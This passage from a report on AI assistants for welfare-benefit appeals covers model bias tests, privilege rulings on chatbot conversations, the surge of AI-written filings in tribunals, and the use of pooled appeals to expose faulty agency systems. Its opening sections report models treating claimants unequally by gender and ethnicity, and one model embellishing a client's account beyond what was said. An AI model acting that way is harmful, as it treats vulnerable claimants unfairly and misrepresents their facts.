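Llama 3 and Qwen3 were both less likely to tell women and non-binary people that they were eligible for benefits than to tell men, although the eligibility rules didn't depend on gender. On legal questions, Llama 3 gave women and non-binary people more favourable answers than it gave men. Qwen3 favoured Black users over white ones and gave less favourable answers to people of mixed ethnicity. Because the bias differs between models and subjects, an operator can't correct it with one adjustment.

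These differences were widespread but small on average. In some of the five subjects that Kearney and colleagues studied, answers to over half the questions differed significantly between women and men or between Black and white users. But a statistical test on thousands of conversations can detect tiny differences. The average effects in the charts were less than about 0.1 in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" by under three percentage points. A gap of two points would rarely change one woman's answer, but it would affect about 2,000 women in every 100,000.

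The experiment has other limits. It measured whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. The earlier conversations were mostly unrelated to the questions, and some people may have stated their identity outright. The researchers also chose the legal questions on which each model was least certain, which probably made those answers easier to sway. They didn't select the benefits questions this way.

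DLawBench used newer models and varied the client's manner while keeping the facts the same. Its simulated clients could be cooperative, dependent (deferential and unsure what matters), withdrawn or adversarial. The models helped adversarial clients nearly as much as cooperative ones, but did worse with dependent and withdrawn clients. When one withdrawn client gave short, evasive answers, Kimi-K2.6 filled the gaps with a stronger story than the client had told. These results point to a serious problem for an appeals assistant, since many claimants are exhausted, ashamed or afraid of officials. They don't show whether newer models still treat women differently.

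A claimant can't detect unequal treatment because she sees only her own answer. The operator can limit it by having the assistant turn her account into neutral fields, such as income, dates and household members, and using code to apply the eligibility rules to them. The code then applies the rules the same way however she writes, but her writing style can still affect which questions the model asks. The assistant should therefore keep a list of required facts and mark each one as known or unknown before it assesses the case.

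### Confidentiality and privilege

Legal privilege lets a client withhold her communications with a lawyer from the other side and the court, but a claimant who asks a chatbot for the same advice may have no such protection.

The adviser who cited the Horleston case had also uploaded Home Office decision letters to ChatGPT and asked for summaries to send to his clients. A welfare rights worker could easily do the same with a benefits letter. The judges in *Munir* held that uploading confidential documents to an "open-source" tool such as ChatGPT places them on the internet in the public domain, which breaches the client's confidentiality and waives privilege. They contrasted such tools with closed ones such as Microsoft Copilot. Official guidance to judges, quoted in Carter Camerons' *The court gave privilege and the court has taken privilege away*, similarly treats anything typed into a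 public chatbot as "published to all the world".

This is doubtful as a description of the technology. ChatGPT is not open-source software in the usual sense, and a document uploaded to it doesn't become a web page that anyone can read. The Chancellor of the High Court, in a speech published as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2026), said there may be "more to be said" about what happens to information in public AI systems, but warned that nobody can assume it stays confidential. Even if a chatbot were secure, its advice might not be privileged in English law, because privilege for legal advice covers advice from lawyers, and in 2013 the Supreme Court refused to extend it to tax accountants.

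A separate English rule, litigation privilege, may help claimants who prepare their own cases. It protects material that someone creates mainly for a legal dispute, and Mondaq's *New York court finds client chats with generative AI tool Claude* points out that no lawyer has to be involved. It is less certain how far the rule applies to a benefits appeal, where the tribunal asks its own questions.

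American judges have disagreed about chatbot conversations. The main dispute concerns the work product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation.

| Case (2026) | Who used the chatbot | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Heppner*, federal court, New York | A criminal defendant with lawyers, on his own initiative | Not protected |
| *Warner v. Gilbarco*, federal court, Michigan | A person suing without a lawyer | Protected |
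| *Morgan v. V2X*, federal court, Colorado | A person suing without a lawyer | Protected, but he had to name the tool |
| *Recchio's case*, state court, New York | A man defending a civil claim without a lawyer | Protected; the other side plans to appeal |

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *US Courts Find Privilege Applies To Use Of Public AI Tools* (2026) explains the Michigan and Colorado rulings. The Michigan judge reasoned that a person gives up this protection by disclosing material to an opponent, or in a way that makes an opponent likely to get it, and that typing it into ChatGPT does neither. The Colorado judge thought it reasonable to expect some privacy from an AI tool even though a company stores the conversation. In the state case, the judge blocked the opponents' demand that OpenAI turn over Recchio's records, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT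 Records* (2026).

Rakoff had reached the opposite result in *Heppner* because Claude isn't a lawyer, its privacy policy allowed Anthropic to use and disclose conversations, and Heppner's lawyers hadn't asked him to use Claude. A claimant may therefore have the least protection in a criminal investigation, where she needs it most. The rulings in favour of self-represented people came from civil lawsuits, so they don't settle what happens in an administrative fair hearing.

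Rakoff did suggest that if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use Claude, it might have counted as their agent. The International Bar Association's *In initial rulings, US federal courts split* notes that the early rulings left open both this question and the status of tools supplied under business contracts. The argument for protection should be stronger for an assistant that works under a legal aid lawyer's direction, with a contract that keeps conversations private, than for a public chatbot. The assistant's operator should be careful with standard disclaimers, because Rakoff relied partly on Claude's statement that it couldn't give legal advice when he decided that Heppner hadn't used it to obtain legal advice.

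The contract should also limit how long the software company can keep claimants' conversations. Before the claimant types anything, the assistant should tell her who can read the conversation and that a court might order its disclosure. It should remove names and reference numbers that the model doesn't need. The operator may have to keep a log of sources and checks for the tribunal, but that log shouldn't include the claimant's unguarded remarks.

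### False confidence and the comparison with no help

A claimant who sees a finished letter may think she doesn't need anyone else's help. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, people who used AI became more confident in their choices and, on average, more accurate. Confidence is useful if it gets a frightened person to appeal, but harmful if she cancels an appointment with a legal aid lawyer because the draft looks professional.

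She can't judge the draft by looking for false statements, either, because an analysis can be faithful to her account and still miss the point that decides the case. In DLawBench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.93 for supporting its claims with what the client had said, but much lower on the legal issues. The assistant should list what it hasn't checked, such as a medical record or the risk to her current award, and bring in an adviser whenever the type of case requires one, whether or not she feels unsure.

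Defenders of these tools can fairly object that many claimants have no adviser to lose. According to guidance for judges quoted by the Upper Tribunal in *Gunnarsson*, chatbots "may be the only source of advice or assistance some litigants receive". The Chancellor thinks their use by unrepresented people is, in one sense, good for access to justice. The documents these people submit can be very long and are sometimes wrong, but judges quite often find the case clearer and more coherent than they expected.

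Whether an assistant harms someone can depend on the help they would otherwise get. Suppose 1,000 people receive wrong decisions, and only 100 of them could see an adviser. Without an assistant, 60 of those 100 get their decisions corrected, as do 45 of the other 900. With the assistant, 180 of the 900 succeed. But if the first 100 use it instead of seeing an adviser, only 35 of them succeed.

| | Could see an adviser (100) | No adviser available (900) | Decisions corrected |
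|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 60 | 45 | 105 |
| Everyone uses the assistant alone | 35 | 180 | 215 |
| Assistant refers the first group to advisers | 60 | 180 | 240 |

The assistant does much more good than harm, even though it fails 25 people whom advisers would have helped. Refusing to release it because it is worse than an adviser would leave the 900 with almost nothing. The operator can avoid most of the harm by asking at the start whether the claimant has an adviser or could see one before her deadline.

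Some failures by an assistant leave a claimant worse off than if she had received no help. If she would otherwise have done nothing, an imperfect letter that fails does her little harm. But she is much worse off if the assistant loses her a £300 award or draws out an admission of fraud, since neither would have happened if she had done nothing. The operator should therefore tolerate some weakness in ordinary drafting, where the alternative is often no appeal at all, and be much stricter about steps that could take away something she already has.

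Some claimants would probably otherwise use a general chatbot, which has none of these precautions. An assistant that warns about deadlines and risks could be an improvement even for people who would never have contacted an adviser. But if it asks for so many confirmations that they return to the general chatbot, its precautions won't protect them. The operator should save the slowest checks for decisions that are hard to reverse, such as those involving fraud or existing awards.

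## What happens to tribunals and agencies when many people appeal with AI

Every appeal written with an assistant's help joins a queue of other claimants. Administrative burden kept most people from appealing, so tribunals and agencies have rarely had to plan for everyone who could. Courts in several countries now report sharp rises in the number and length of filings, and many judges blame AI.

### More cases and longer ones

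Schmitz and colleagues use the term "agentic flooding" for an AI-driven surge in the number or complexity of requests that strains a public service. To find examples, they had a language model with web access suggest 2,288 services to investigate, covering 13 areas of government in each of 12 countries. Models then gathered evidence, and a researcher reviewed each recommendation to keep or drop a case. To qualify, a case needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to submit, evidence that demand had changed, and an official or reputable outside source who attributed the change to AI. Only 84 cases, from 11 jurisdictions, met all three conditions.

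In 87% of these cases, people used a language model to write text and handled the rest of the process themselves. Requests became longer or more complex in 76 cases and more numerous in 50. Nine cases concern benefits, and 19 concern courts and legal services. The British cases include comments on councils' draft local plans and money claims filed online.

The dataset shows that officials and informed observers in many countries have noticed similar changes. It can't show how common flooding is, because the search collected only positive examples and only 25 cases have yearly volume figures. Cases were included only if somebody had blamed AI, so the dataset leaves out surges nobody connected with AI and may include cases where an official blamed AI wrongly.

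Germany has some of the most detailed figures. Its social courts hear disputes about benefits, rarely charge claimants, and don't require a lawyer. Claimants who can't wait for a full case can apply urgently for a provisional order. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) cites a survey by a judges' journal that found 10% more ordinary cases in 2025 than in 2024 and 47% more urgent ones. The rise has since accelerated. Sell's *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (2026) reports that urgent cases against job centres, which pay basic income support, rose by 125% in January to July 2026 compared with the same months of 2025. Objections, the German form of internal review, rose by 31%.

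The filings are also longer. Urgent applications often run to 20 pages or more. Die Sachsen News' *Bericht* (2026) mentions suits of up to 300 pages in Saxony, and some German letters in the flooding dataset exceed 4,000 pages.

A tribunal's workload is the number of appeals multiplied by the time each takes to handle. Suppose a tribunal receives 1,000 appeals a month, decides 1,000, and has 4,000 waiting, so a new appeal takes about four months. If appeals rise by 20%, the backlog grows to 6,400 after a year, which is more than six months' work. If each appeal also takes 25% longer to handle, the same staff decide only 800 a month, and the backlog after a year is 8,800, which is 11 months' work.

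Australia's Fair Work Commission, which handles workplace disputes, received a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023 and about 44,000 in 2024–25. Its president, Justice Adam Hatcher, expected between 50,000 and 55,000 in 2025–26. *Will AI Create a Caseload Problem for Justice?*, by Tomlinson and Meers, quotes him as saying that AI is the main cause and that the commission's performance "has now started to slip". It also quotes Sir Geoffrey Vos, then the head of civil justice in England and Wales, who predicted that AI might "vastly increase" claims in courts and tribunals there.

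More people are representing themselves in US federal courts. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, examined civil cases in 89 districts, excluding prisoners' cases. For nearly two decades, between 9.5% and 12.1% of these cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share rose from 11.6% in 2022 to 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases grew by 86%, from 22,234 to 41,377, while cases in which everyone had a lawyer grew by 21%.

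### Whether AI caused the rise

A filing that cites an invented judgment is good evidence that the claimant used AI, but it doesn't show whether she would have appealed anyway. German courts don't count AI-written filings, and the federal government had no reliable figures on them, according to the Bundesregierung's *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026), its answer to a parliamentary question.

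Urgent applications to the social court in Duisburg rose by 53% in 2025, from 705 to 1,080. The court's annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), attributes much of this rise to AI, but it also mentions that a regional authority changed its policy on nursery assistants, which led to many disputes, mostly urgent ones. Germany has since replaced its basic income benefit with a stricter one, and the newspaper taz describes a father who no longer receives money for his children. Claimants' groups point to growing hardship as another possible cause.

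The court was also busier before chatbots existed. It received 10,850 new cases in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 but 19% fewer than in 2016. VdK (2026), a welfare association, calculates that new social court cases fell by 182,099 across Germany between 2010 and 2024. Some of the present strain comes from courts having less capacity. Duisburg had the equivalent of 31.3 full-time judges in 2024 and 29.4 in 2025. Together with the increase in cases, this raised new cases per judge by 21%.

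The American study has the best evidence on cause because it includes a comparison group. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary civil cases with prisoners' petitions in the same districts, since a local change in court practice should affect both. By 2025, self-representation had risen by 6.6 percentage points more in the ordinary cases, or 5.7 points after adjusting for earlier trends. It rose most where people have to write their own complaint. In civil rights cases, 38% of plaintiffs had no lawyer in 2025, compared with an average of 26% in 2010–2022. Filings in California's small claims courts, where the claim is a one-page form, didn't rise. One would expect this pattern if AI had made drafting easier, although Zhang and colleagues accept that the timing can't rule out other gradual changes.

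In social security appeals, the closest match to the cases an appeals assistant would handle, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer fell, by contrast, from 6.4% to 4.0%. Most of these claimants have representatives whose fees are capped by law, so they may have had less reason to turn to a chatbot. The figure doesn't measure how many people appealed, and these cases reach a federal court only after the agency's own hearings. Still, it suggests that affordable representation can limit self-representation even when AI is freely available.

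Tomlinson and Meers want researchers to find out how AI increases demand, if it does. A chatbot might tell people about a right they hadn't heard of, or it might only write the letter for people who already knew about it. If demand rises because more people learn about their rights, the increase would probably continue even if tribunals made their forms very short.

### Pointless filings and hidden claims

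Christine Fuchsloch, president of Germany's Federal Social Court, warned in August 2026 that urgent cases could block the courts. The headline of her interview with Rath (2026), in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht*, refers to AI-generated filings "that lead to nothing". *KI belastet Sozialgerichte und gefährdet Ansprüche* (2026), by the judges' association Neue Richter\*innenvereinigung, gives examples. Some chatbots advise people to file an urgent application before they have asked the job centre for the benefit. Others draft an application for unemployment benefit without mentioning that the person must first register as unemployed. Claimants then ignore the judge's requests for documents, apparently because they leave the whole case to the chatbot.

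Urgent cases take priority, so other people wait. In Duisburg, orders in urgent cases rose from 246 to 387 in 2025, while judgments in ordinary cases fell from 636 to 574. Even so, the average length of an ordinary case fell from 14.8 months to 13.65, and the backlog grew by only 4.4%. The court evidently coped with the first year of the surge, but the average covers only finished cases, so any new delays would show up in it late.

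Claimants' groups answer that many of the people who appeal are right. Sell reports that in 2025, between a quarter and a third of completed objections to job centre decisions led to at least a partial correction, as did about a third of court cases. In 51% of the successful objections, the agency had made a mistake or failed to do something. With about half a million objections that year, this implies that roughly 64,000 to 85,000 succeeded because of agency errors. Legal help is also scarce. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law, and the state pays a lawyer €42 for advising someone who can't afford legal advice.

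Both sides can be right, because the difficulty of appealing is a poor test of merit. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person without a lawyer appeals if the chance of success multiplied by the value of the claim exceeds the cost of preparing it. Suppose a claimant values the time and stress of an appeal at £200. She will drop an 80% chance of winning £200, which is worth £160 on average, and pursue a 5% chance of winning £6,000, which is worth £300. If AI cuts the cost to £40, the strong small claim becomes worth pursuing, but so does a 5% chance of winning £1,000, which is worth £50. Making appeals easier therefore brings in people with strong claims who would have been deterred, along with people who will almost certainly lose.

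Settling the dispute would require the success rate of the additional cases, which the overall rate doesn't show. Suppose a court's decided cases rise from 1,000 to 1,500 and its success rate falls from 24% to 20%. Successes rise from 240 to 300, so the 500 additional cases added only 60 successes (12%). In Saxony, according to Medienservice Sachsen, claimants won at least part of 26% of decided cases in 2022, 23% in 2024 and 21% most recently. This decline is consistent with weaker cases reaching the courts, but the figures don't separate AI-written filings from others and leave out cases that the agency conceded.

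### How governments respond, and who loses

Governments have responded in just over half of the 84 flooding cases, usually with small measures such as guidance on using AI. Schmitz and colleagues expect most surges to be manageable. They worry most that governments will choose whatever works fastest, which usually means making it harder to apply or appeal.

In November 2026, Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for social court cases, and a welfare association objected, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (2026). The justice ministers of the German states then called for measures against AI-written urgent applications. They want to examine a contribution from claimants, but their resolutions aren't binding (Schebitz, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, 2026). A Hessian proposal from before the surge, Justizministerkonferenz's *Das Phänomen des Vielklägers* (2023),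 had already suggested charging people who sue frequently.

A fee hurts people with little cash and people with small claims, however strong their cases are. People often file urgent applications because they can't pay for food or rent. Refunding the fee to winners would help discourage weak cases. A €30 fee would then cost someone with an 80% chance of winning €6 on average, and someone with a 5% chance €28.50. But both would have to pay the €30 upfront. Britain charged fees in employment tribunals from 2013 until the Supreme Court struck them down in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor* (2017). Claims fell by about two-thirds, and the share that succeeded also fell, so the fees did not mainly deter weak cases.

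Justizministerkonferenz (2025) asked the federal government to consider a time limit on requests to reopen final benefit decisions, or a ban on such requests after a court has ruled. Either measure would stop some people from litigating the same point for years, but it would also shut out anyone who discovers an error late, as many people in Michigan did.

The Fair Work Commission is adding a question about AI use to its forms. The answers would provide some of the missing evidence on whether AI is responsible for the number of cases, though disclosure won't reduce that number. People who answer honestly may have their cases taken less seriously, a particular concern for those who used AI to overcome a language barrier. A tribunal can avoid this by collecting the answers for statistics and keeping them out of the file that the judge reads.

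Structured forms have boxes for particular facts, which leaves a model little room to add 20 pages of argument. They suit disputes about dates and amounts, but work badly for claimants whose problem doesn't match any of the boxes or who can't use the website. Redesigning a service can also take years and may require legislation. In the Justizministerkonferenz's *Experimentierklauseln in den Prozessordnungen der Fachgerichtsbarkeiten* (2026), Germany's justice ministers supported clauses that would let specialised courts, including the social courts, test new digital procedures.

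More judges and clerks would shorten the queue without turning anyone away, but recruitment is slow and taxpayers or other services would bear the cost. That cost is modest. North Rhine-Westphalia's draft budget for 2025 gave its social courts €136 million, about 0.13% of the state's spending, so a tenth more capacity might cost around €14 million a year. Extra staff may still not be enough if appeals keep increasing. The Fair Work Commission's performance began to slip even though it had already tried to increase its capacity.

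Governments introduced their own AI tools in 21 of the 84 cases. Germany's federal government says Lower Saxony is developing MAKI, a system to help judges analyse files in mass litigation. Such tools could find the relevant paragraph in a 300-page suit, but their summaries may omit the one unusual fact on which a case depends. A judge who reads only the summary can't notice the omission, and the claimant loses without knowing why. Courts and agencies that use summaries should send them to claimants for correction before deciding the case.

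When many people raise the same legal question, a tribunal can decide a few test cases and put the others on hold. Richterbund Hessen's *Justiz im Wandel* (2026), a German magazine for judges and prosecutors in Hesse, supports this approach for challenges to public-sector pay, including judges' own, to avoid thousands of identical lawsuits. It says members will get a template for their objections. Benefit claimants could use the same arrangement, but waiting would be harder for them, so the agency should keep paying them, or pause collection of the disputed debt, until the test case ends.

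Agencies can also reduce appeals by making fewer mistakes. No claimant with a valid case loses from that.

### Designing an assistant for a busy tribunal

An assistant acts for its user, so it shouldn't talk them out of a reasonable appeal to save the tribunal work. But most of what wastes a judge's time also harms the claimant. An urgent application that skips a compulsory step fails, and a judge can easily miss a decisive payslip on page 140 of a submission.

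The assistant should therefore first check whether the user has applied for the benefit, whether the agency has made a decision, and whether she must request an internal review before appealing. If a court would reject the case as premature, the assistant should help her complete the missing step, and refer her to an adviser if she can't wait for the result.

Submissions should be short by default. Two pages are enough for many disputes about income or dates, with the evidence numbered and attached. The software can enforce a limit and instruct the model to remove general statements of law, repeated facts and descriptions of how unfair the agency has been. A claimant whose illness varies from day to day may need more space, so the limit should be adjustable.

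Putting each issue in a separate ground of appeal also saves the judge time if the strongest ground comes first. A judge who accepts that the agency used the wrong wage figures may not need to read the rest. Models can easily produce a dozen possible objections to any decision, so the assistant should drop those it can't support.

Claimants can easily file duplicate appeals by accident. A worried claimant may return to the assistant three times in a week, and each conversation could end with a new appeal. The assistant should keep a record of what she has sent and add new evidence to the existing case in one batch. It also needs a rule for replacement decisions, because an amended award can look like a copy of the old letter but require its own challenge.

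The assistant should also keep helping the claimant after she files. When the tribunal asks for a bank statement, it should tell her exactly which pages to send and by when. German judges complain about unanswered requests, and a claimant who doesn't answer may lose a case she could have won.

When the assistant advises against a hopeless appeal, it should suggest something more useful. If a British claimant accepts that her Universal Credit debt is correct, asking for smaller deductions or a waiver may help her sooner than going to a tribunal, which can't cancel the debt. If she decides to appeal anyway, a one-page appeal takes everyone less time than a long one.

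Finally, the assistant could send the tribunal structured data along with the letter. For the shop worker whose wages an agency had averaged, the record might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | 6 March 2017, debt of $2,275 plus $227.50 penalty |
| Issue | Earnings in each fortnight |
| Agency's figure | $500 in each of 13 fortnights on benefit |
| Claimant's figure | $0 in each of those fortnights |
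| Evidence | Employer's certificate, page 13; bank statements, pages 14–20 |
| Result requested | Cancel the debt and penalty; refund any payments |
| Urgency | Agency is collecting the debt |
| Other open cases | None |

If an assistant submitted a table of the key facts and figures with the claimant's letter, a clerk could see in seconds what the parties disagree about and whether the claimant is losing money while she waits. The tribunal could find other cases with the same issue and ask the agency to supply its calculation in the same format, so that software can find the first figure that differs. The tribunal would have to publish a standard that any charity's assistant can use, and accept the same information on paper or by telephone. It should not hear appeals sooner because the claimant used an assistant. The claimant would also have to approve the table, because a judge might read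 it before her letter, and an error in it could hurt her case as much as an error in the letter.

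## Using many appeals to find a faulty system

A parent whose Child Benefit stops after a family holiday may be able to prove that she came home, but she can't tell whether HMRC has made the same mistake about thousands of other families. An organisation that handles many of their appeals could spot the pattern. In autumn 2025 journalists found it by hand. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* describes how its reporters started with families in Northern Ireland, then worked with the Guardian and found wrongly suspended payments across the country. HMRC changed its process within two to four weeks of the first signs of trouble, according to the National Audit Office, but by then thousands of families had already lost their payments. If enough of the early cases had reached one appeals assistant, its operator might have seen the pattern in September.

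### From single cases to a group

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) compares two American reporting systems. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must reply. The researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying those complaints together. Officials who run the national database of vaccine side effects look for problems that people report unusually often after a particular vaccine, and they have discovered several this way. Most appeal systems are like the complaints system in that they answer each person and then close the file.

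An appeals assistant can work more like the vaccine database if its operator follows five steps:

1. Record every decision in the same form. The entry should include the agency, the rule, the data source, the error found, the outcome, and how the claimant heard about the service. "Won at the tribunal" and "agency gave in before the hearing" need separate codes.
2. Group similar cases. Ordinary code can sort them by agency, rule and data source. A language model can suggest groups that no field covers, such as people who came home by a different route.
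3. Compare the group's overturn rate with the rate for otherwise similar appeals.
4. Have an expert read the files. She may find one faulty data source behind all of them, or twenty unrelated mistakes.
5. Pass a confirmed pattern to somebody who can act on it, such as a lawyer, an ombudsman, a journalist or a member of the legislature.

Unfinished cases can make a system's error rate look too low. HMRC first told MPs that it had confirmed the eligibility of 3,673 of the 23,794 parents whose payments it had suspended, or 15%. The Detail later put the share of wrongly targeted parents at 63%. In the early figure, every open case counted as a correct suspension. The operator should instead compare cases that began in the same month and have had the same time to finish.

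### When a high success rate is only chance

Suppose 30% of appeals of a certain kind normally succeed, but 12 of the 20 in one group do. If nothing is unusual about the group, the chance of exactly *k* successes is C(20, *k*) × 0.3ᵏ × 0.7²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(20, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases from 20. Adding the results for every *k* from 12 to 20 gives a chance of about 0.5% that 12 or more appeals would succeed.

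That result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the service is watching many groups. With 200 groups of this size, it should expect about one such result by chance (200 × 0.005), and the probability of at least one is 64%. A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable risk of a false alarm by the number of groups. To keep the overall risk below 5%, each group must pass a threshold of 5% ÷ 200 = 0.025%.

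| Result in one group | Probability if the true rate is 30% | False alarms expected in 200 such groups |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 20 succeed | 0.51% | 1.0 |
| 15 of 20 succeed | 0.004% | 0.01 |
| 24 of 40 succeed | 0.008% | 0.02 |

Twelve successes in 20 cases are therefore enough to justify an afternoon of an expert's time, but not an accusation. If the 60% success rate holds for another 20 cases, the group passes the threshold.

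These figures assume that the operator checks only once. Checking every week raises the risk of a false alarm. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) uses a test that allows for continuous checking, which an appeals service can adapt. The operator starts each group with an imaginary £1 and bets against the assumption that its success rate is 30%. In a simple version, each success multiplies the money by 1.7 and each failure multiplies it by 0.7. If the true rate is 30%, the bet is fair, since 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 1, and the chance that the £1 ever grows to £4,000 is at most 1 in 4,000. Setting the alarm at £4,000 therefore keeps the total risk of a false alarm across 200 groups to at most 5%, however often the operator checks. Twelve successes in 20 appeals turn the £1 into only about £34, and 24 in 40 into about £1,130, but 30 in 50 turn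 it into about £6,500, which is enough to raise the alarm.

No statistical test can correct for who uses the service. If well-documented appeals succeed 60% of the time and others 20%, and a quarter of all appeals are well documented, the overall success rate is 30%. If a trade union refers only members who have kept their payslips, its group will succeed 60% of the time even if the agency treats everyone alike. The operator should compare cases that arrived by the same route, and check whether one adviser or one tribunal member handled most of the group.

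A low success rate can also hide a fault, as it did when Dutch courts kept rejecting parents' appeals, so the operator should also watch how many cases each group brings. The vaccine researchers compare a group's share of the reports with its share of the people affected. If Northern Ireland had 3% of the families in a scheme but 15% of the reports of wrongful suspension, it would be over-represented by a factor of five. If families there were at most twice as likely as average to report the same harm, the harm would be at least 2.5 times as common there as average. This conclusion depends on the assumption about reporting, which a local advertising campaign could easily make false.

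The researchers tried their method on US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination. One version of the test, which used 29 groups defined by age and sex, flagged men aged 18 to 29 in March 2021, after 61 reports. But the researchers already knew which side effect to look for, and an appeals service usually wouldn't know what problem to look for. If it finds a suspicious group by searching its records, it should test the suspicion on new cases.

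### The Early Warning System

Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) has collected benefit cases in this way since 2013, though without the statistics. Its Early Warning System began in Scotland and now covers the whole UK. *The Early Warning System* (Pybus, Page and colleagues, 2021) explains that advisers describe cases on an online form, and CPAG adds problems that reach its own advice service. Its staff look for recurring faults and take them to officials, MPs and the courts.

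During the first COVID-19 lockdown, the government advised people to claim Universal Credit. Cases from advisers showed that some families lost money by switching from older benefits, and the government changed its advice. Pybus and colleagues attribute the change to CPAG's Early Warning System and evidence from other organisations, although one of them works for CPAG. The charity also used its cases in a witness statement for a judicial review about disabled people who had lost an extra payment. More recently, it gave MPs evidence about the risks of using AI in fraud investigations, according to its *EWS eBulletin* (2025).

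Advisers choose which cases to submit, so the system can show that a problem exists but not how common it is. It may also miss problems that advisers have come to accept as normal, though CPAG can ask its network for examples of anything it suspects. An appeals assistant would record every case, including the routine ones needed to work out how common a problem is, but it wouldn't have an experienced adviser's sense that something is odd. The two would work well together, with advisers suggesting problems for the assistant to count.

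### Where to take a pattern

| Route | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test case | A disputed rule and clear facts | The agency can settle with the claimant |
| Class action | Money owed to many people | It can take years |
| Ombudsman | Delay and poor administration | The agency may give false answers |
| Journalist | An obvious error that is easy to fix | Claimants may lose their privacy |
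| Legislature | A harmful rule that courts consider lawful | Members may do nothing |

An operator can use several of these routes at once. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* reports that articles in The Detail and the Guardian preceded the National Audit Office's investigation of the child benefit scheme. A parliamentary committee also questioned HMRC.

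*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) traced 43 organised challenges to AI systems to see what made institutions change. Challenges succeeded fastest when the harm was plain, somebody had clearly caused it, and the institution had an easy alternative. In 2020, for example, the British government quickly dropped an algorithm that had set school-leavers' exam grades and used teachers' assessments instead. HMRC had an easy alternative too, because it could bring back the employment check from its pilot. An operator that reports a pattern should therefore propose a fix the agency can make quickly.

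Idaho had more to lose, and the dispute there has lasted about 14 years. Disabled people challenged a formula that cut their Medicaid care budgets. When the state called the formula a trade secret, they argued that it had denied them a fair chance to contest the cuts. This argument let them win without first proving what was wrong with the formula. The state agreed to replace the system in 2017 but had still not finished by 2026. Pi and colleagues chose cases that had attracted public attention, so their study can't show how often challenges succeed, and less publicized challenges may go differently.

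### Settlements, concessions and rulings that agencies don't follow

An agency can protect a faulty practice by conceding to each person who challenges it. In Arkansas, officials made exceptions for individual claimants but resisted an audit of the algorithm that had cut their home care hours. If an agency concedes each appeal just before the hearing, no tribunal rules on the practice. The next claimant then has even less to find than claimants did in Robodebt, where the tribunal made decisions but did not publish them.

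The assistant's records can make up for some of this. If they show that the agency conceded 30 of 35 appeals about the same data source, they are good evidence that it doesn't defend its use of that source when challenged, though they don't set a precedent. The assistant should ask for a written reason for every concession.

An appeal that ends in a settlement can still help reveal a faulty system. Public Law Project's *DWP to stop cold calling disabled people to make low benefit offers* describes K, a disabled woman who had appealed against a low PIP award. A DWP official phoned her from a withheld number, offered a little more, and gave her an hour to decide. The official warned that she could lose everything at the tribunal, and didn't tell her that she could take the offer and still appeal. K accepted. Charities had gathered similar accounts from other claimants, which suggested that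 the problem went beyond one official. One of the charities, Law for Life, had been collecting them for more than two and a half years.

The DWP refused to change its practice until the day before the High Court was due to hear K's claim, when it agreed to rewrite its guidance and retrain its staff. K got the change she wanted without the risk of losing, but other claimants got no judgment to cite. The published court order sets out the DWP's promises, so advisers can at least check whether it keeps them.

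Such checks are necessary even after a court victory. In 2025 the Upper Tribunal ruled that the DWP had discriminated against a carer, MJ, by cutting a payment that protected her income when she moved to Universal Credit. CPAG then received many "lookalike" cases in which officials hadn't applied the ruling. It sent them to the DWP in July and questioned the accuracy of the guidance that followed. The DWP issued a corrected version in October. CPAG's page for *Secretary of State for Work and Pensions v MJ* also lists a case in which the DWP took almost a year after the final judgment to amend its guidance. An assistant should keep counting a group's cases after a win, because a fall in new cases is better evidence of change than an announcement.

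### One claimant's win and everyone else's

Suppose an agency wrongly withholds £80 a month from a claimant and from 5,000 other people. After a year, it offers her the £960 she is owed. She can accept and be paid next week, or continue her appeal for a ruling that could restore £400,000 a month to the others. The assistant should tell her about the offer at once and say plainly that refusing it would mainly help other people. In Britain she may have no choice, because an appeal normally lapses when the DWP replaces the decision with a more favourable one.

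The organisation running the assistant has a conflict of interest, since it may badly want the precedent. The lawyer who advises her on the offer should not be the one planning the wider case. To depend less on her, the organisation can bring the case with several claimants, so that one settlement doesn't end it, or look for someone like K, who stood to gain no payout and sued to protect others.

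A charity can sometimes sue the DWP in its own name, and the DWP can't end such a challenge by repaying one person. The Work Rights Centre, whose clients had suddenly lost their Universal Credit payments, used freedom of information requests to investigate the DWP's use of automation. In a formal letter before legal action, Public Law Project (2024) argued on the charity's behalf that using automation to suspend payments in this way was unlawful.

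Other claimants can suffer while a test case continues. According to CPAG's *When a ‘test case’ is pending*, the DWP may postpone deciding their cases, or decide them as if the claimant in the test case had lost and correct the decisions later if that claimant wins. In *Right to reside*, Stevens advised people whose Universal Credit decisions or appeals were on hold while the government took the *Fratila* case to the Supreme Court. People in that position may need emergency help with food and rent far more than they need a precedent.

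Waiting to appeal can also cost people money because of the anti-test-case rule on arrears. If the ruling takes two years, a person missing £80 a month could lose £1,920. The assistant should therefore tell everyone with a matching case to lodge their own appeal now.

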